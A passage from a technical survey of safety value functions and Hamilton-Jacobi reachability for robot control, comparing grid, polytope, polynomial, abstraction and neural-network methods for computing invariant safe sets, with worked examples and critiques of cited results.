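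### Giving later moments more weight

The same 2021 paper introduced the control barrier-value function, which has the rate condition built into its equation. For a deadline T it is

B_κ(x, t) = min over strategies of max over control signals of min over s from t to T of e^(κ(s−t)) h(x(s)).

This is the opposite of discounting, since later values of h count for more. As with discounted h, the weight leaves the sign unchanged, so B_κ(x, t) ≥ 0 exactly when the controller can respect the limits until T. The function solves

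0 = min{ h − B_κ, ∂B_κ/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇B_κ·f + κB_κ }.

With κ = 0, this is the usual equation for V with a deadline. For other values of κ, the rate condition is that the second term must be non-negative. A policy that is optimal for V cannot let h fall where V equals h, but a policy that is optimal for B_κ can let it fall at the rate κh. In a test on a system much like the cart, with a deadline 5 time units away, the controller reached its target with κ = 0.5 but was too cautious to reach it with κ = 0 or κ = 0.2.

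The paper describes the resulting set as the largest possible, which is true for safety until the deadline. This set contains Ω* and usually other states too. In another test, a simulated car had to pass obstacles and reach a goal. A filter using B_κ let the car through, while one using the infinite-horizon V* did not. Letting the car through is an advantage only if safety after the deadline does not matter or is ensured some other way.

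As the time horizon T goes to infinity, the value function can jump from a non-negative number to minus infinity at the boundary of Ω*. Inside Ω*, the value stays between 0 and h. For a system that fails and stays at h = −1, however, the score is −e^(κ(T−t)), which decreases without bound as T grows.

### Working outwards from a small set

In their paper on forward reachability, Choi and colleagues avoid this by reversing the direction of time. They start with a set C and define its inevitable forward reachable tube as the states that no trajectory can reach without first passing through C. More exactly, the controller tries to find a past that avoids C, and the disturbance tries to prevent it. Let h_C be positive inside C and negative outside. The value function is

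V_F(x) = max over past strategies of min over past controls of max over t ≤ 0 of e^(κt) h_C(x(t)).

The weight e^(κt) shrinks further into the past, so V_F is bounded and its update is a contraction. Because the weight grows forwards in time, the equation contains the term +κV_F, as the rate condition requires. Choi and colleagues compare the infinite-horizon formulations as follows, where "no" under continuity or uniqueness means the property can fail.

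| Value function | Bounded | Continuous | Only one solution | Equation contains the rate condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, h discounted | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Backward, no discount (V*) | yes | no | no | no |
| Barrier-value function | no | no | no | yes |
| Forward, discounted | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The "no" for V* in the last column refers to the form of its equation, which requires that V* can be kept from falling at all. V* still satisfies the weaker rate condition wherever it has a gradient. The first function can't be used to choose controls inside Ω* because it is flat there.

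The forward function has all four properties, but if the tube has a smooth boundary, the tube is the smallest robust invariant set that contains C rather than the largest one inside K. The designer must also choose C within Ω* without knowing Ω*. Conversely, any barrier function with α(r) = κr, set to zero outside its own set, is the forward value function of that set.

Here too, trajectories can escape through corners. When the system is a cart without disturbance and C is a disc, the tube has two corners where escape is unavoidable. Choi and colleagues therefore train a network to represent a smooth function that is at least h_C and satisfies the rate condition. They prove that any function meeting both conditions exactly is a barrier function whose set contains the tube. In their one test, C had radius 4 and the permitted disc had radius 9. The guaranteed rate of change on the learned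 boundary must not be negative, but its minimum was −0.0002, so the network narrowly fails to meet the theorem's conditions.

### In discrete time, V* is always a barrier function

A discrete-time rate condition contains no gradient, so it can be applied even where V* is not differentiable. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses this to prove that V* is a robust barrier function on all of Ω*, for every β with β(r) ≤ r.

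The proof uses the safety Q-function, Q*(x, u, d) = min{ h(x), V*(f(x, u, d)) }. Take any state x in Ω*, so that V*(x) ≥ 0. The fallback policy π* achieves the best guaranteed Q-value, which equals V*(x), and V*(x) is at least β(V*(x)). At least one control therefore satisfies

min over d of Q*(x, u, d) ≥ β(V*(x)).

Q* is never larger than V* at the next state, so any such control also satisfies

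V*(f(x, u, d)) ≥ β(V*(x)) for every d,

which is the rate condition. Conversely, a control that satisfies the rate condition satisfies the inequality for Q*, because h(x) ≥ V*(x) ≥ β(V*(x)). The two conditions are thus equivalent on Ω*. Since V* ≥ 0 describes Ω* and Ω* lies inside K, the proof is complete.

The theorem follows easily from the fact that π* never lowers V*. The version with Q* is the useful one in practice because a filter can check it without knowing f. At each step, the filter picks the control closest to the task policy's choice among those with min over d of Q*(x, u, d) ≥ β(V*(x)). Any such control leads to a next state with V* ≥ 0, where the filter again has a control to choose. Setting β(r) = r prevents V* from falling, while β(r) = 0.9r lets it fall by up to a tenth per step, which corresponds to κ = 20 on the cart.

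For large systems, Oh and colleagues approximate Q* by adversarial training, in which a controller network and a disturbance network compete. The resulting filter departs from the theorem in two ways. First, the training uses the discounted safety equation, whose exact solution counts some states as safe even though no controller can guarantee safety from them. Second, minimising over the disturbance d for every candidate control would be too slow, so another disturbance network, trained against many different controllers, supplies a single d for each state and control.

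### The pendulum and the quadruped

Oh and colleagues first tested the method on a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright while a bounded force disturbs it. They compared the learned set with the exact one, computed on a grid, and with two hand-written barrier functions. One came from earlier work that had no control limit, and it is not valid when the motor is limited. They derived the other for the limited motor. At the upright position, these two functions allow speeds of up to 0.5 and 0.98 radians per second. The true limit is about 3.0, by a braking calculation like the one for the cart. In the plots, the learned set nearly fills the exact one.

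For each filter, they also started 20 runs near the edge of its set and applied the worst disturbance that a numerical search had found for that filter. All runs stayed safe, including those with the invalid function. The test therefore shows how much larger the learned set is but does not distinguish a valid certificate from an invalid one.

The second test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 controls. The disturbance was a force of up to 50 newtons, applied anywhere on the torso and in any direction. A run failed if a monitored corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The task policy walked the robot towards the right of the map.

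| Controller | Safe runs out of 50 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the rate condition | 50 | 100% |
| Switching filter | 19 | 38% |
| Task policy without a filter | 8 | 16% |

With an exact V*, the switching filter would also have been safe in every run that started in Ω*. Its failures came from errors in the learned functions, and Oh and colleagues argue that intervening at the last moment amplifies these errors. The rate condition intervenes earlier, which leaves a margin for these errors. It also changed the task policy's controls less and the robot kept walking, whereas the switching filter often kept the robot from making progress.

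The 100% figure applies to one learned attacker, and the filter uses the same disturbance network to predict the attack. A different attacker might find pushes that the network never proposes. The paper's robustness result assumes that the network is locally optimal, and even then covers only disturbance policies whose parameters are close to the network's, not every force of up to 50 newtons. Fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of several percent. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the exact theory does not carry over to the networks and refer to separate verification methods.

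### "Safe value functions" are something else

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) use a similar name for a different function. They study the ordinary value function of reinforcement learning, a discounted sum of rewards, with a penalty p subtracted when the system fails. They call it safe if every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure from all states where that is possible and earns the most reward among policies that avoid failure. Unlike V*, this function depends on the task, and its sign has no special meaning. Their systems have no disturbance, so the relevant set is the viability kernel.

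They prove that a finite penalty is enough if every doomed state fails within some fixed number of steps T, whatever the controller does. From a doomed state, the penalty lowers the value by at least pγ^T, so a large enough p makes entering such a state worse than any safe alternative. Inside the kernel, safe policies never pay the penalty, so raising p further does not change which of them is best. Every penalty above

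p* = γ^(−T) [ R_D (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ]

works. R_D is the highest reward in a doomed state, R_out the highest for a control that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in the lowest for one that does. V_min is the lowest value that the best safe policy has anywhere in the kernel.

The factor γ^(−T) can make the required penalty very large. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V_min is 0. If doomed states fail within 10 steps, a penalty of 13 is enough at γ = 0.99. The cart without disturbance can take about 400 steps to fail, which raises the required penalty to about 5,500 at the same γ. At γ = 0.999, the cart needs a penalty of only about 495, because the learner discounts the future less.

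*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same reasoning with a penalty C applied at every step after a failure. If failure follows within H steps and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, staying safe always gives a higher discounted return than failing when C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The designer rarely knows T or V_min, since both depend on the kernel, and T may not exist. In the earlier example x' = 2x + u, a state outside Ω* can take arbitrarily many steps to fail if it starts close enough to the boundary. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that smooth models often predict unbounded times to failure, though they consider this unrealistic for many physical systems. Setting a very large penalty as a precaution can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. *ROSARL* (2023) instead estimates a sufficient penalty and updates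 it during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose one, but there is no guarantee while the estimate is too low.

The result also depends on allowing no risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a small probability of failure is acceptable and there are two controls, one safe and one that earns a reward but leads to failure. Only one penalty makes the best acceptable mixture of the two controls optimal, and at that penalty every other mixture scores equally well, including always choosing the control that leads to failure.

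## Computing the set from a known model, and the cost of dimension

The cart's Ω* follows from a braking formula, and a designer can sometimes guess a barrier function and check it. For most systems, neither approach gives the maximal set. A designer who knows f can instead run the recursion for Ω* or the iteration for V* numerically. Both operate on sets or functions over the whole state space, which a computer can only store in simplified form. That form determines which systems a method suits, whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate the set, and how fast the computing time and memory grow with the number of state variables.

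### Values on a grid

The most general method stores one value at each point of a regular grid. Akametalu and colleagues start with h at every grid point and repeat the update

V(xᵢ) ← min{ h(xᵢ), max over u of min over d of I[V](f(xᵢ, u, d)) }

until the values settle. The next state usually lies between grid points, so I[V] interpolates. It takes a weighted average of the values at the corners of the surrounding cell, and with n state variables a cell has 2ⁿ corners.

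Interpolation errors build up over many steps. In the cart example with pushes of up to 0.5, a grid with 101 points per axis has a spacing of 0.04. Full braking against the worst push lowers the speed by 0.0025 per step, a sixteenth of the spacing, so the update mixes 15/16 of the value at the old speed with 1/16 of the value at the next lower grid speed. Solving this update at the grid points gives a stopping distance of v² + 0.04v instead of v². At speed 1 the boundary moves from position 1 to 0.96, and the set loses about 1.5% of its area. Smaller time steps don't help, because the extra distance at a given speed depends only on the spacing.

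For the cart this error is on the safe side, because V* is concave and interpolation never overestimates a concave function. The distance to a round obstacle is convex, so interpolation can overestimate it. In the earlier example x' = 2x, the grid value at 0 stays at 1 while all others fall to −1. Interpolation then marks every state within half a grid spacing of 0 as safe, although only 0 is. A grid solution is therefore not guaranteed to be either an inner or an outer approximation.

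Most toolboxes solve the continuous-time equation. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. At each grid point, the program estimates the gradient of V from neighbouring values, picks the best control and the worst disturbance for that gradient, and adds the resulting rate of change times a short time step to V. It also smooths V slightly to keep the computation stable at kinks. The time step must be short enough that the state crosses no more than about one cell, so a finer grid also needs more steps. With N points on each of n axes, the work grows like N^(n+1), so doubling the resolution in four dimensions takes 32 times as much computation.

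Bui and colleagues timed their library on a desktop processor with 16 threads:

| State variables | Memory at 100 points per axis | Points per axis in the test | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 MB | 100 | 0.56 s |
| 4 | 800 MB | 60 | 19 s |
| 5 | 80 GB | 40 | 0.72 s or 7 s |
| 6 | 8 TB | 25 | 24 hours |

The run times are not all for the same system, and the paper gives two different times for five variables. An older MATLAB toolbox took 10 times as long with four variables and could not solve the six-variable problem. Bui and colleagues consider six variables the practical limit on a computer with 32 GB of memory, and even then the grid is coarse. With 25 points per axis, the interpolation error on the cart at speed 1 would be 0.17.

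Storing the sets for M different deadlines takes M times as much memory. *Computation of Reachable Sets Based on Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation with Running Cost Function* (Liao and Liang, 2022) avoids this for problems of reaching a target. It stores a single function that gives the shortest time to reach the target from each state, and the set for any deadline can be read from that function.

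Graphics processors have made the computation much faster without changing how its running time grows with the number of variables and grid points. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve the two-aircraft problem, with three variables and 51 points per axis, in 9 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot to repeat inside its control loop. A pursuit problem with four variables takes 16 milliseconds at 31 points per axis and 0.22 seconds at 51. The increase is a factor of 13.5, close to the 12 expected from N^(n+1) growth. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants" and, for systems with more than four variables, recommend splitting the system or learning the value function.

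The numerical scheme can affect the computed set more than the precision of the arithmetic does. On the four-variable problem, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set was about 7% smaller than that of an established solver. The two programs used different methods to extend the values beyond the edge of the grid and to smooth them. When they used the same methods, the difference fell to 0.6% or less. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic changed the set by at most 0.1%. All these sets cover only a limited time, 2 seconds in the aircraft problem, so the states outside them are known to be safe only for that long.

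### Polytopes for linear systems

For a linear system x' = Ax + Bu + d, a computer can store the sets K_n of the recursion without a grid. A polytope is a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities, one for each face. If K and the sets of controls and disturbances are polytopes, so is every K_n, and one pass has four steps:

1. Move each face of K_n inwards by the farthest that a disturbance can push the state across it.
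2. Write the requirement that Ax + Bu lies in this smaller set as inequalities in x and u, and add the limits on u.
3. Eliminate u, which leaves the states for which a suitable control exists.
4. Add the inequalities that describe K.

The third step, projection, takes the most computation. To eliminate a single control, the program combines every inequality that bounds it from below with every one that bounds it from above, so ten of each give 100 new inequalities. Many of these are redundant, but in the worst case the number of faces grows exponentially with the number of passes. The number grows slowly for the cart, where K has four sides and each pass adds about two, so after some 800 passes Ω* is a polygon with about 1,600 sides.

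The recursion may also go on forever. Rungger and Tabuada work through the example

x₁' = x₂ + d,  x₂' = x₁ + x₂ + u + d,  with |u| ≤ 100 and |d| ≤ 1,

where the limits are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, x₂ ≤ 3x₁ − 50 and x₂ ≥ 26. The control is so strong that the controller can choose the next x₂ freely, apart from the disturbance. Call its choice c, and let b be the lower bound on x₂ in the current set. To stay above b, the controller needs c ≥ b + 1. To respect the second limit against every d, it needs c ≤ 3x₂ − 52. Both are possible only if x₂ ≥ (b + 53)/3. Each pass therefore replaces b by (b + 53)/3, which gives 26, 26.33, 26.44 and so on. The bound approaches 26.5 but never reaches it.

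A linear system is controllable if unlimited controls could steer it from any state to any other. Rungger and Tabuada report that the recursion finishes for controllable linear systems without disturbance if the limits are finite unions of boxes in suitable coordinates. It often doesn't finish when the limits are general polytopes.

### Stopping early

K_n guarantees safety for only n steps, because from K_n the controller can only be sure of reaching the larger set K_{n−1}. In the example, a state with x₂ = 26.45 satisfies the bound after two passes. If d stays at −1, the controller can at best bring x₂ to 26.35, then 26.05, then 25.15, which violates the constraint.

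Growing a set from the inside avoids this. Let C₀ be a known robust invariant set, and let C_{n+1} contain the permitted states from which some control leads into C_n under every disturbance. C₁ contains C₀ because C₀ is robust invariant, and by the same reasoning each later set contains the one before. From any state in C_{n+1}, some control leads into C_n under every disturbance, and C_{n+1} contains C_n. Every set in the sequence is therefore robust invariant, so the computation can stop at any time.

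In the earlier example x' = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the outer sets were |x| ≤ 1 + 1/2ⁿ. Starting from the single state 0, the inner sets are |x| ≤ 1 − 1/2ⁿ. After six passes, the two sets bound the true limit between 0.984 and 1.016. With a disturbance, the state 0 alone is usually not robust invariant, so the designer has to find a larger starting set. Growing the inner set also misses any safe region from which the controller cannot steer into the starting set.

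Rungger and Tabuada give two ways to turn the outer recursion into an invariant set for controllable linear systems. The first yields an outer approximation and, with n state variables, stops when every state in K_i lies within a small distance ε of K_{i+n}. Each state in K_i is then the sum of a state in K_{i+n} and a small offset. The controller follows the recursion for the first part, which leads back to K_i in n steps, uses a little extra control to cancel the offset in the same n steps, and then repeats. This requires loosening the limits on state and control by δ = cε, where a linear program gives the constant c in advance. The final set contains Ω* and is robust invariant for the loosened limits. In the example, δ is about 0.03 after a few passes. If the limits are physical and cannot be loosened, the designer has to run the computation with limits tightened by δ, and the set may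 then no longer contain all of Ω*.

The second way yields an inner approximation by adding an artificial disturbance of size up to ρ. The recursion stops when every state in K_i lies within ρ of K_{i+1}. Some control then keeps the next state inside K_i even after any added error of up to ρ. Rungger and Tabuada conclude that without the added error the next state lies in K_{i+1}, which would make K_{i+1} robust invariant.

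They state this for sets of any shape, but the last step is valid only if K_{i+1} is convex. For example, let x' = 2x + u, where u is either −1 or +1 and there is no disturbance, let K be the interval from −1 to 1, and let ρ = 0.1. The first pass leaves the states with 0.05 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.95, and the stopping test succeeds at once. But from x = 0.5 the two controls lead to 0 and 2, both outside the set. The method can be repaired with a stricter test, which stops only when K_{i+1} contains every state whose whole ρ-neighbourhood lies in K_i. The difference between the tests matters in practice because obstacles make K non-convex.

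They also tested the outer method on a larger problem, a rotorcraft with four state variables, up to ten obstacles and disturbances of up to 20% of the available acceleration. They did not observe the exponential growth in the number of faces. In one case with five obstacles, the recursion met its accuracy target of 0.01 after three passes. The long time step of 2.6 seconds helped, since the craft could stop from top speed in about 3 seconds. The cart, which has a time step of 0.005, needs 800 passes.

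### Polynomials and semidefinite programs

When f is a polynomial, its invariant sets rarely have flat faces, but polynomial inequalities can describe them. A sum of squares of polynomials is never negative, and a computer can search for such sums by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2013) uses this method to compute outer approximations of the set for systems with a control but no disturbance.

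In discrete time, the idea is to find a polynomial q and a fixed number α between 0 and 1 such that

q(x) ≥ α q(f(x, u)) for every permitted x and every available u.

If q(x) is negative, its magnitude grows by a factor of at least 1/α at every step, whatever the controller does. But q is bounded on K, so the state must eventually leave K. Every state with q(x) < 0 is therefore unsafe, so the states with q(x) ≥ 0 include all of Ω*.

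For x' = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the choice q(x) = 1 − x² and α = 1/2 works, because

q(x) − ½ q(2x + u) = (x + u)² + ½(1 − u²).

The right-hand side is a square plus a term that the limit on u keeps non-negative. This proves that every state with |x| > 1 is unsafe, and here the outer approximation equals Ω*.

In *Robust Invariant Sets Computation for Switched Discrete-Time Polynomial Systems*, Xue and co-authors compute inner approximations for systems with a disturbance but no control. With signs changed to match the convention here, they look for a polynomial B that never decreases in one step from a permitted state, whatever the disturbance, and never exceeds h at any state reachable from K in one step. On a trajectory that starts with B ≥ 0, the first forbidden state would have B ≤ h < 0, which is impossible because B has not decreased.

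Each method handles only one player, the control or the disturbance, because a sum-of-squares condition must hold for every value of its variables. In a system with no disturbance, proving a state unsafe requires a condition that holds for every control, and in a system with no control, proving a state safe requires one that holds for every disturbance. With both players, an inner approximation requires that for each state, some control works for every disturbance, and a sum-of-squares condition can't express the existence of such a control. The designer can fix a polynomial policy first, but then obtains at most the set S^π of that policy.

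The degree of the polynomial determines both the accuracy and the cost. A higher degree can follow the boundary more closely, and Korda and colleagues prove that their outer approximations converge to the maximal set as the degree rises. The main matrix in the program has one row for each monomial of up to half the degree:

| Variables (state and control) | Degree 4 | Degree 8 | Degree 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
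| 2 | 6 | 15 | 28 |
| 5 | 21 | 126 | 462 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 | 8,008 |
| 20 | 231 | 10,626 | 230,230 |

At a fixed degree, the size of the matrix grows polynomially with the number of variables, much more slowly than a grid. But nobody knows in advance what degree a given accuracy requires, and a matrix with 8,008 rows already has 32 million unknowns. For polynomial systems without a control, *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) shows that, under mild assumptions, finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the maximal invariant set exactly.

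### Cells instead of points

A finite abstraction divides K into cells and treats each one as a single state. For each cell and each of finitely many controls, the program lists every cell that the system might enter next from any state in the cell under any disturbance. It then solves a safety game by running the recursion for Ω*, which removes a cell if every control might lead from it to a removed cell or out of K. This takes at most as many passes as there are cells, and the remaining cells form a robust invariant set. Unlike values computed at grid points, the result covers every state in those cells.

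The process finishes because the program rounds to whole cells. For x' = 2x + u with cells of width 0.25, the limit goes from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.25, and then to 1.125, which the program rounds down to 1, where it stops. Without rounding, the limit would keep shrinking toward 1 and the recursion would never end.

Rounding can also leave the computed set empty. Suppose the cart's grid has cells of width 0.04 and the usual time step of 0.005. In one step, no control can move every state in a cell out of the cell's speed range, but a state near the cell's right edge can cross into the next cell. The abstract opponent may therefore move the cart one cell to the right at every step without losing speed, despite braking. It can do the same to the left, so the program removes every cell. A longer time step fixes this, provided the program also checks for violations during the step.

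A program that keeps every cell in which some state might survive computes an outer approximation. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) first computes outer sets on a graph of cells, then runs a similar algorithm on a modified system to get an inner set. The method in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) finds an inner set only if some invariant set can tolerate additional error. The rounding uses up this tolerance, so finer cells require less of it. As with a grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

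### Splitting a system into parts

Some systems separate into smaller ones. Two carts with separate motors have four state variables in total, but the pair is safe exactly when each cart is, so two two-dimensional computations can replace a four-dimensional one. At 100 points per axis, the program then stores 20,000 values instead of 100 million. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) shows how to reconstruct the full solution exactly for such systems. In discrete time, the safe set stays exact even if the same push acts on both carts, because each motor must be able to handle every push.

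If both carts instead receive the same control and there is no disturbance, their accelerations are equal, so the difference between their speeds never changes. Unless that difference is zero, the distance between the carts eventually exceeds 4, the length of the track. From almost every pair of states, at least one cart therefore leaves the track whatever the control, and Ω* has zero volume. Computing each cart's set separately and combining the two still accepts 69% of all permitted pairs.

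This error is called a leaking corner. *Threshold Strategy for a Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to inconsistent controls. Each part is safe under its own best control, but the system can apply only one control at a time. When failure of either part is a failure of the whole, the combined set is always an outer approximation of the true safe set, so it can include unsafe states. Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) detect the error in larger computations by tracking whether each intermediate set is an inner or outer approximation.

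Obstacles reverse the situation, because a collision requires both coordinates to be in the wrong range at the same time. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) splits a car that drives at constant speed into two parts that share the steering, each with the heading and one of the two position coordinates. Every possible steering puts the car inside a square obstacle at a given time exactly when every possible steering puts each part inside its own strip at that time. Without a disturbance, combining the sets computed for the two parts gives the exact set for the car. With 251 points per axis, the direct computation took 80 minutes and the split one took 30 seconds.

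That comparison concerns a collision at one instant, while safety requires avoiding collisions at all times. Chen and colleagues therefore take the union of the unsafe sets for all instants up to the deadline. They state that the result is exact if none of these sets is empty, but this condition is not sufficient. Suppose a vehicle on a line must drive to the right at a speed between 1 and 2, and the forbidden positions are those from 0 to 0.1 and all those from 100 onwards. From −10, the vehicle must pass through the first zone, at about time 5 if it drives fast and time 10 if it drives slowly. Because no single instant puts it in the zone for every choice of speed, the union for a deadline of 20 omits −10. Yet none of the sets is empty, because each contains all positions from 100 onwards.

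If two parts of a system have separate controls but influence each other, the designer can treat that influence as an additional disturbance. The combined set is then an inner approximation that shrinks as the influence grows. Other methods compute the value only at the states where the controller needs it, instead of computing the complete set. Weekly and Bayen describe methods that do this using formulas for linear systems and treat the nonlinear remainder as an adversary, which keeps the answer conservative in high dimensions.

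### Reusing an earlier solution

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot exploring with its own sensors would, strictly speaking, need a new solution after every observation. One remedy is to warm-start the iteration from an earlier solution. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) does this when the disturbance bound, the obstacles or the model change.

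As shown earlier, the converged result is exact if the start was nowhere below V*. Otherwise it may be too low, but never too high. In the examples in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019), warm starts were 1.6 times faster than starting from h, and they often reached the correct solution even from a start that was too low.

The starting function matters more if the robot needs an answer before convergence. A function that starts above V* may give intermediate sets that contain unsafe states, while one that starts below V* stays below it because each update preserves the order of two functions. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) uses this to improve a barrier function while the robot is running. If the starting function never exceeds h and the controller can keep its value from falling at all as the robot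 moves, no update lowers the function and every intermediate set is robust invariant. The set grows from the inside, as described earlier, but the updates act on values instead of sets. Weekly and Bayen's solver cannot grow a set this way because it keeps the smaller of the old and new values after every step.

Local updates save more time by recomputing only part of the grid. When a new obstacle appears, the program lowers the values there and then keeps updating points whose successors have changed until no value changes. The result is as accurate as a full computation, because every other point already satisfies the equation. Local updates are less reliable when an obstacle is removed, because the old values are then too low. The program can miss a newly safe region if the system cannot get from there to the old safe set.

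### How hard the problem is in general

No algorithm can decide for every system whether a state belongs to Ω*. A machine with two unbounded counters can run any computation. If each counter value m is stored as 2^(−m), adding one to the counter halves the stored number and subtracting one doubles it, so each step of the machine is a piecewise linear map on a bounded region. If halting is the only failure, the starting state belongs to Ω* exactly when the machine never halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. No procedure can confirm every safe state, although running the machine eventually confirms every unsafe one.

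Rungger and Tabuada's outer method avoids this obstacle for controllable linear systems whose limits are finite unions of polytopes. For any tolerance δ > 0 the designer chooses, the algorithm always finishes and either proves that Ω* is empty or returns a set that is robust invariant when the limits are loosened by δ. If Ω* is empty but would be nonempty under slightly looser limits, the algorithm may give either result.

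Membership in Ω* is always decidable for a finite system, but deciding it can take too long when the system is large. Suppose the state consists of n on/off variables, a logic circuit computes f, and the controller and the opponent each set some of the circuit's inputs at every step. Deciding whether a given state belongs to Ω* is then complete for exponential time, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. This result concerns the worst case, and a system that separates into small parts can be far easier.

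Random sampling does not remove the dependence on dimension either. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) studies the related task of estimating which states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. With N sampled trajectories and n variables, the error shrinks roughly like N^(−1/n), so halving it takes about 4 times as many samples with two variables and 64 times as many with six. In the paper's two-dimensional experiments, the error shrank at close to this rate, including for sets with corners, but more slowly for a set with a sharp cusp.

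Neural networks need no grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 variables. However, training alone does not guarantee that the learned set is an inner approximation.

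## Learning the safety value function

Learning methods train a neural network on sampled states and rely on it to generalise to the rest, so they do not need a grid over the whole state space. One family, from reinforcement learning, uses simulated transitions in which a controller plays against an adversary. The other trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. This approach needs formulas for the dynamics but, in its original form, no simulated trajectories.

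### Policy iteration on a finite system

In their paper on adversarial disturbances, Li and colleagues start with an algorithm for systems with finitely many states. It takes any policy π₀ and repeats two steps:

1. Evaluation: compute the value of the current policy π_k under the disturbance that is worst for it.
2. Improvement: at each state, let the next policy π_{k+1} choose the control whose worst successor has the highest value.

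They use the discounted safety equation, so each evaluation has exactly one solution. Let T^π be one pass of that equation when π chooses the control:

T^π W(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{ h(x), min over d of W(f(x, π(x), d)) }.

Let T be the same pass with the best control at each state, so that TV_γ = V_γ. Let W_k be the discounted value of π_k, so that T^{π_k} W_k = W_k. Then

W_k ≤ T W_k ≤ W_{k+1} ≤ V_γ.

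The first inequality holds because the best control does at least as well as π_k. The second holds because the improvement step chooses π_{k+1} so that one pass with it gives T W_k, which is at least W_k. A higher input never gives a lower output, so further passes with π_{k+1} never lower the values, and they converge to W_{k+1}. The third holds for the same reason, since applying T repeatedly to W_{k+1} never lowers the values, and they converge to V_γ.

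The values therefore never fall, and the set of states with W_k ≥ 0 never shrinks. A system with finitely many states and controls has finitely many policies, so the values eventually stop changing. Then T W_k = W_k, so W_k = V_γ, the only solution of this equation. If γ is close enough to 1, every value in such a system has the correct sign, and the nested sets S^{π_0} ⊆ S^{π_1} ⊆ … eventually reach Ω*.

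Policy iteration, unlike the iteration that starts from h, grows the set from the inside, so if it stops early, the designer still has a robust invariant set and a policy that keeps the system in it. Suppose the first policy brakes the cart at 75%, and its set covers 47% of K. Outside that set, a lower speed always means a higher value, so the improvement step switches to full braking there. The next set is already Ω*, which covers 67% of K.

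Without a discount, the algorithm can fail to improve an unsafe policy. Suppose that at state A, where h = 1, the controller can stay or move to state B, where h = −1 and there is no way back. If the first policy moves to B, both states have the value −1. Staying then looks no better than moving, so the improvement step may leave the policy unchanged. With γ = 0.9, A has the value 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 while B still has −1, so the next policy stays at A.

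### Critic, controller and adversary

The proof requires finitely many states and an exact evaluation in every round. For continuous systems, Li and colleagues use three neural networks instead. The critic Q(x, u, d) estimates the safety Q-function, the controller π(x) chooses the control, and the adversary μ(x) chooses the disturbance. A simulator runs the system with both policies and stores each transition as x, u, d, h(x) and x'. Training then minimises three losses, averaged over a batch of stored transitions:

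- Critic: (Q(x, u, d) − y)², where y = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{ h(x), Q̄(x', π(x'), μ(x')) }.
- Controller: −Q(x, π(x), μ(x)).
- Adversary: +Q(x, π(x), μ(x)).

Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the target y from shifting with every critic update. The losses don't need a formula for f because the simulator supplies x'.

The tabular algorithm minimises over every disturbance when it evaluates a policy. Here the adversary network supplies a single disturbance for each state, so the critic estimates V^{π,μ}, the value against that adversary, rather than V^π. Li and colleagues explain in the dual-robustness paper that a thorough evaluation is intractable in high-dimensional continuous spaces.

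They first tested the networks in 2023 on the cart from the running example, training them with and without a disturbance and plotting the learned boundaries over the exact ones. The two boundaries lie close together in both cases, but the paper doesn't quantify the error. The problem is also easy, with two state variables and a V* that has no jumps. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies the same combination of networks to systems whose dynamics and disturbances are hard to specify explicitly.

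### Why the players can chase each other

The controller tries to raise the same value that the adversary tries to lower, and training them at the same speed can make their choices cycle. The earlier three-state example, x' = x + u + d with u and d each −1 or +1, shows this at state 0. The controller's best reply is u = −d, which keeps the state at 0, and the adversary's best reply is d = u, which drives it out. If each replies to the other's last choice, the pair (u, d) cycles through (+1, +1), (−1, +1), (−1, −1) and (+1, −1). State 0 looks safe in half of these rounds, although V*(0) is −0.5. If the adversary always adapts before the controller's next change, state 0 never looks safe.

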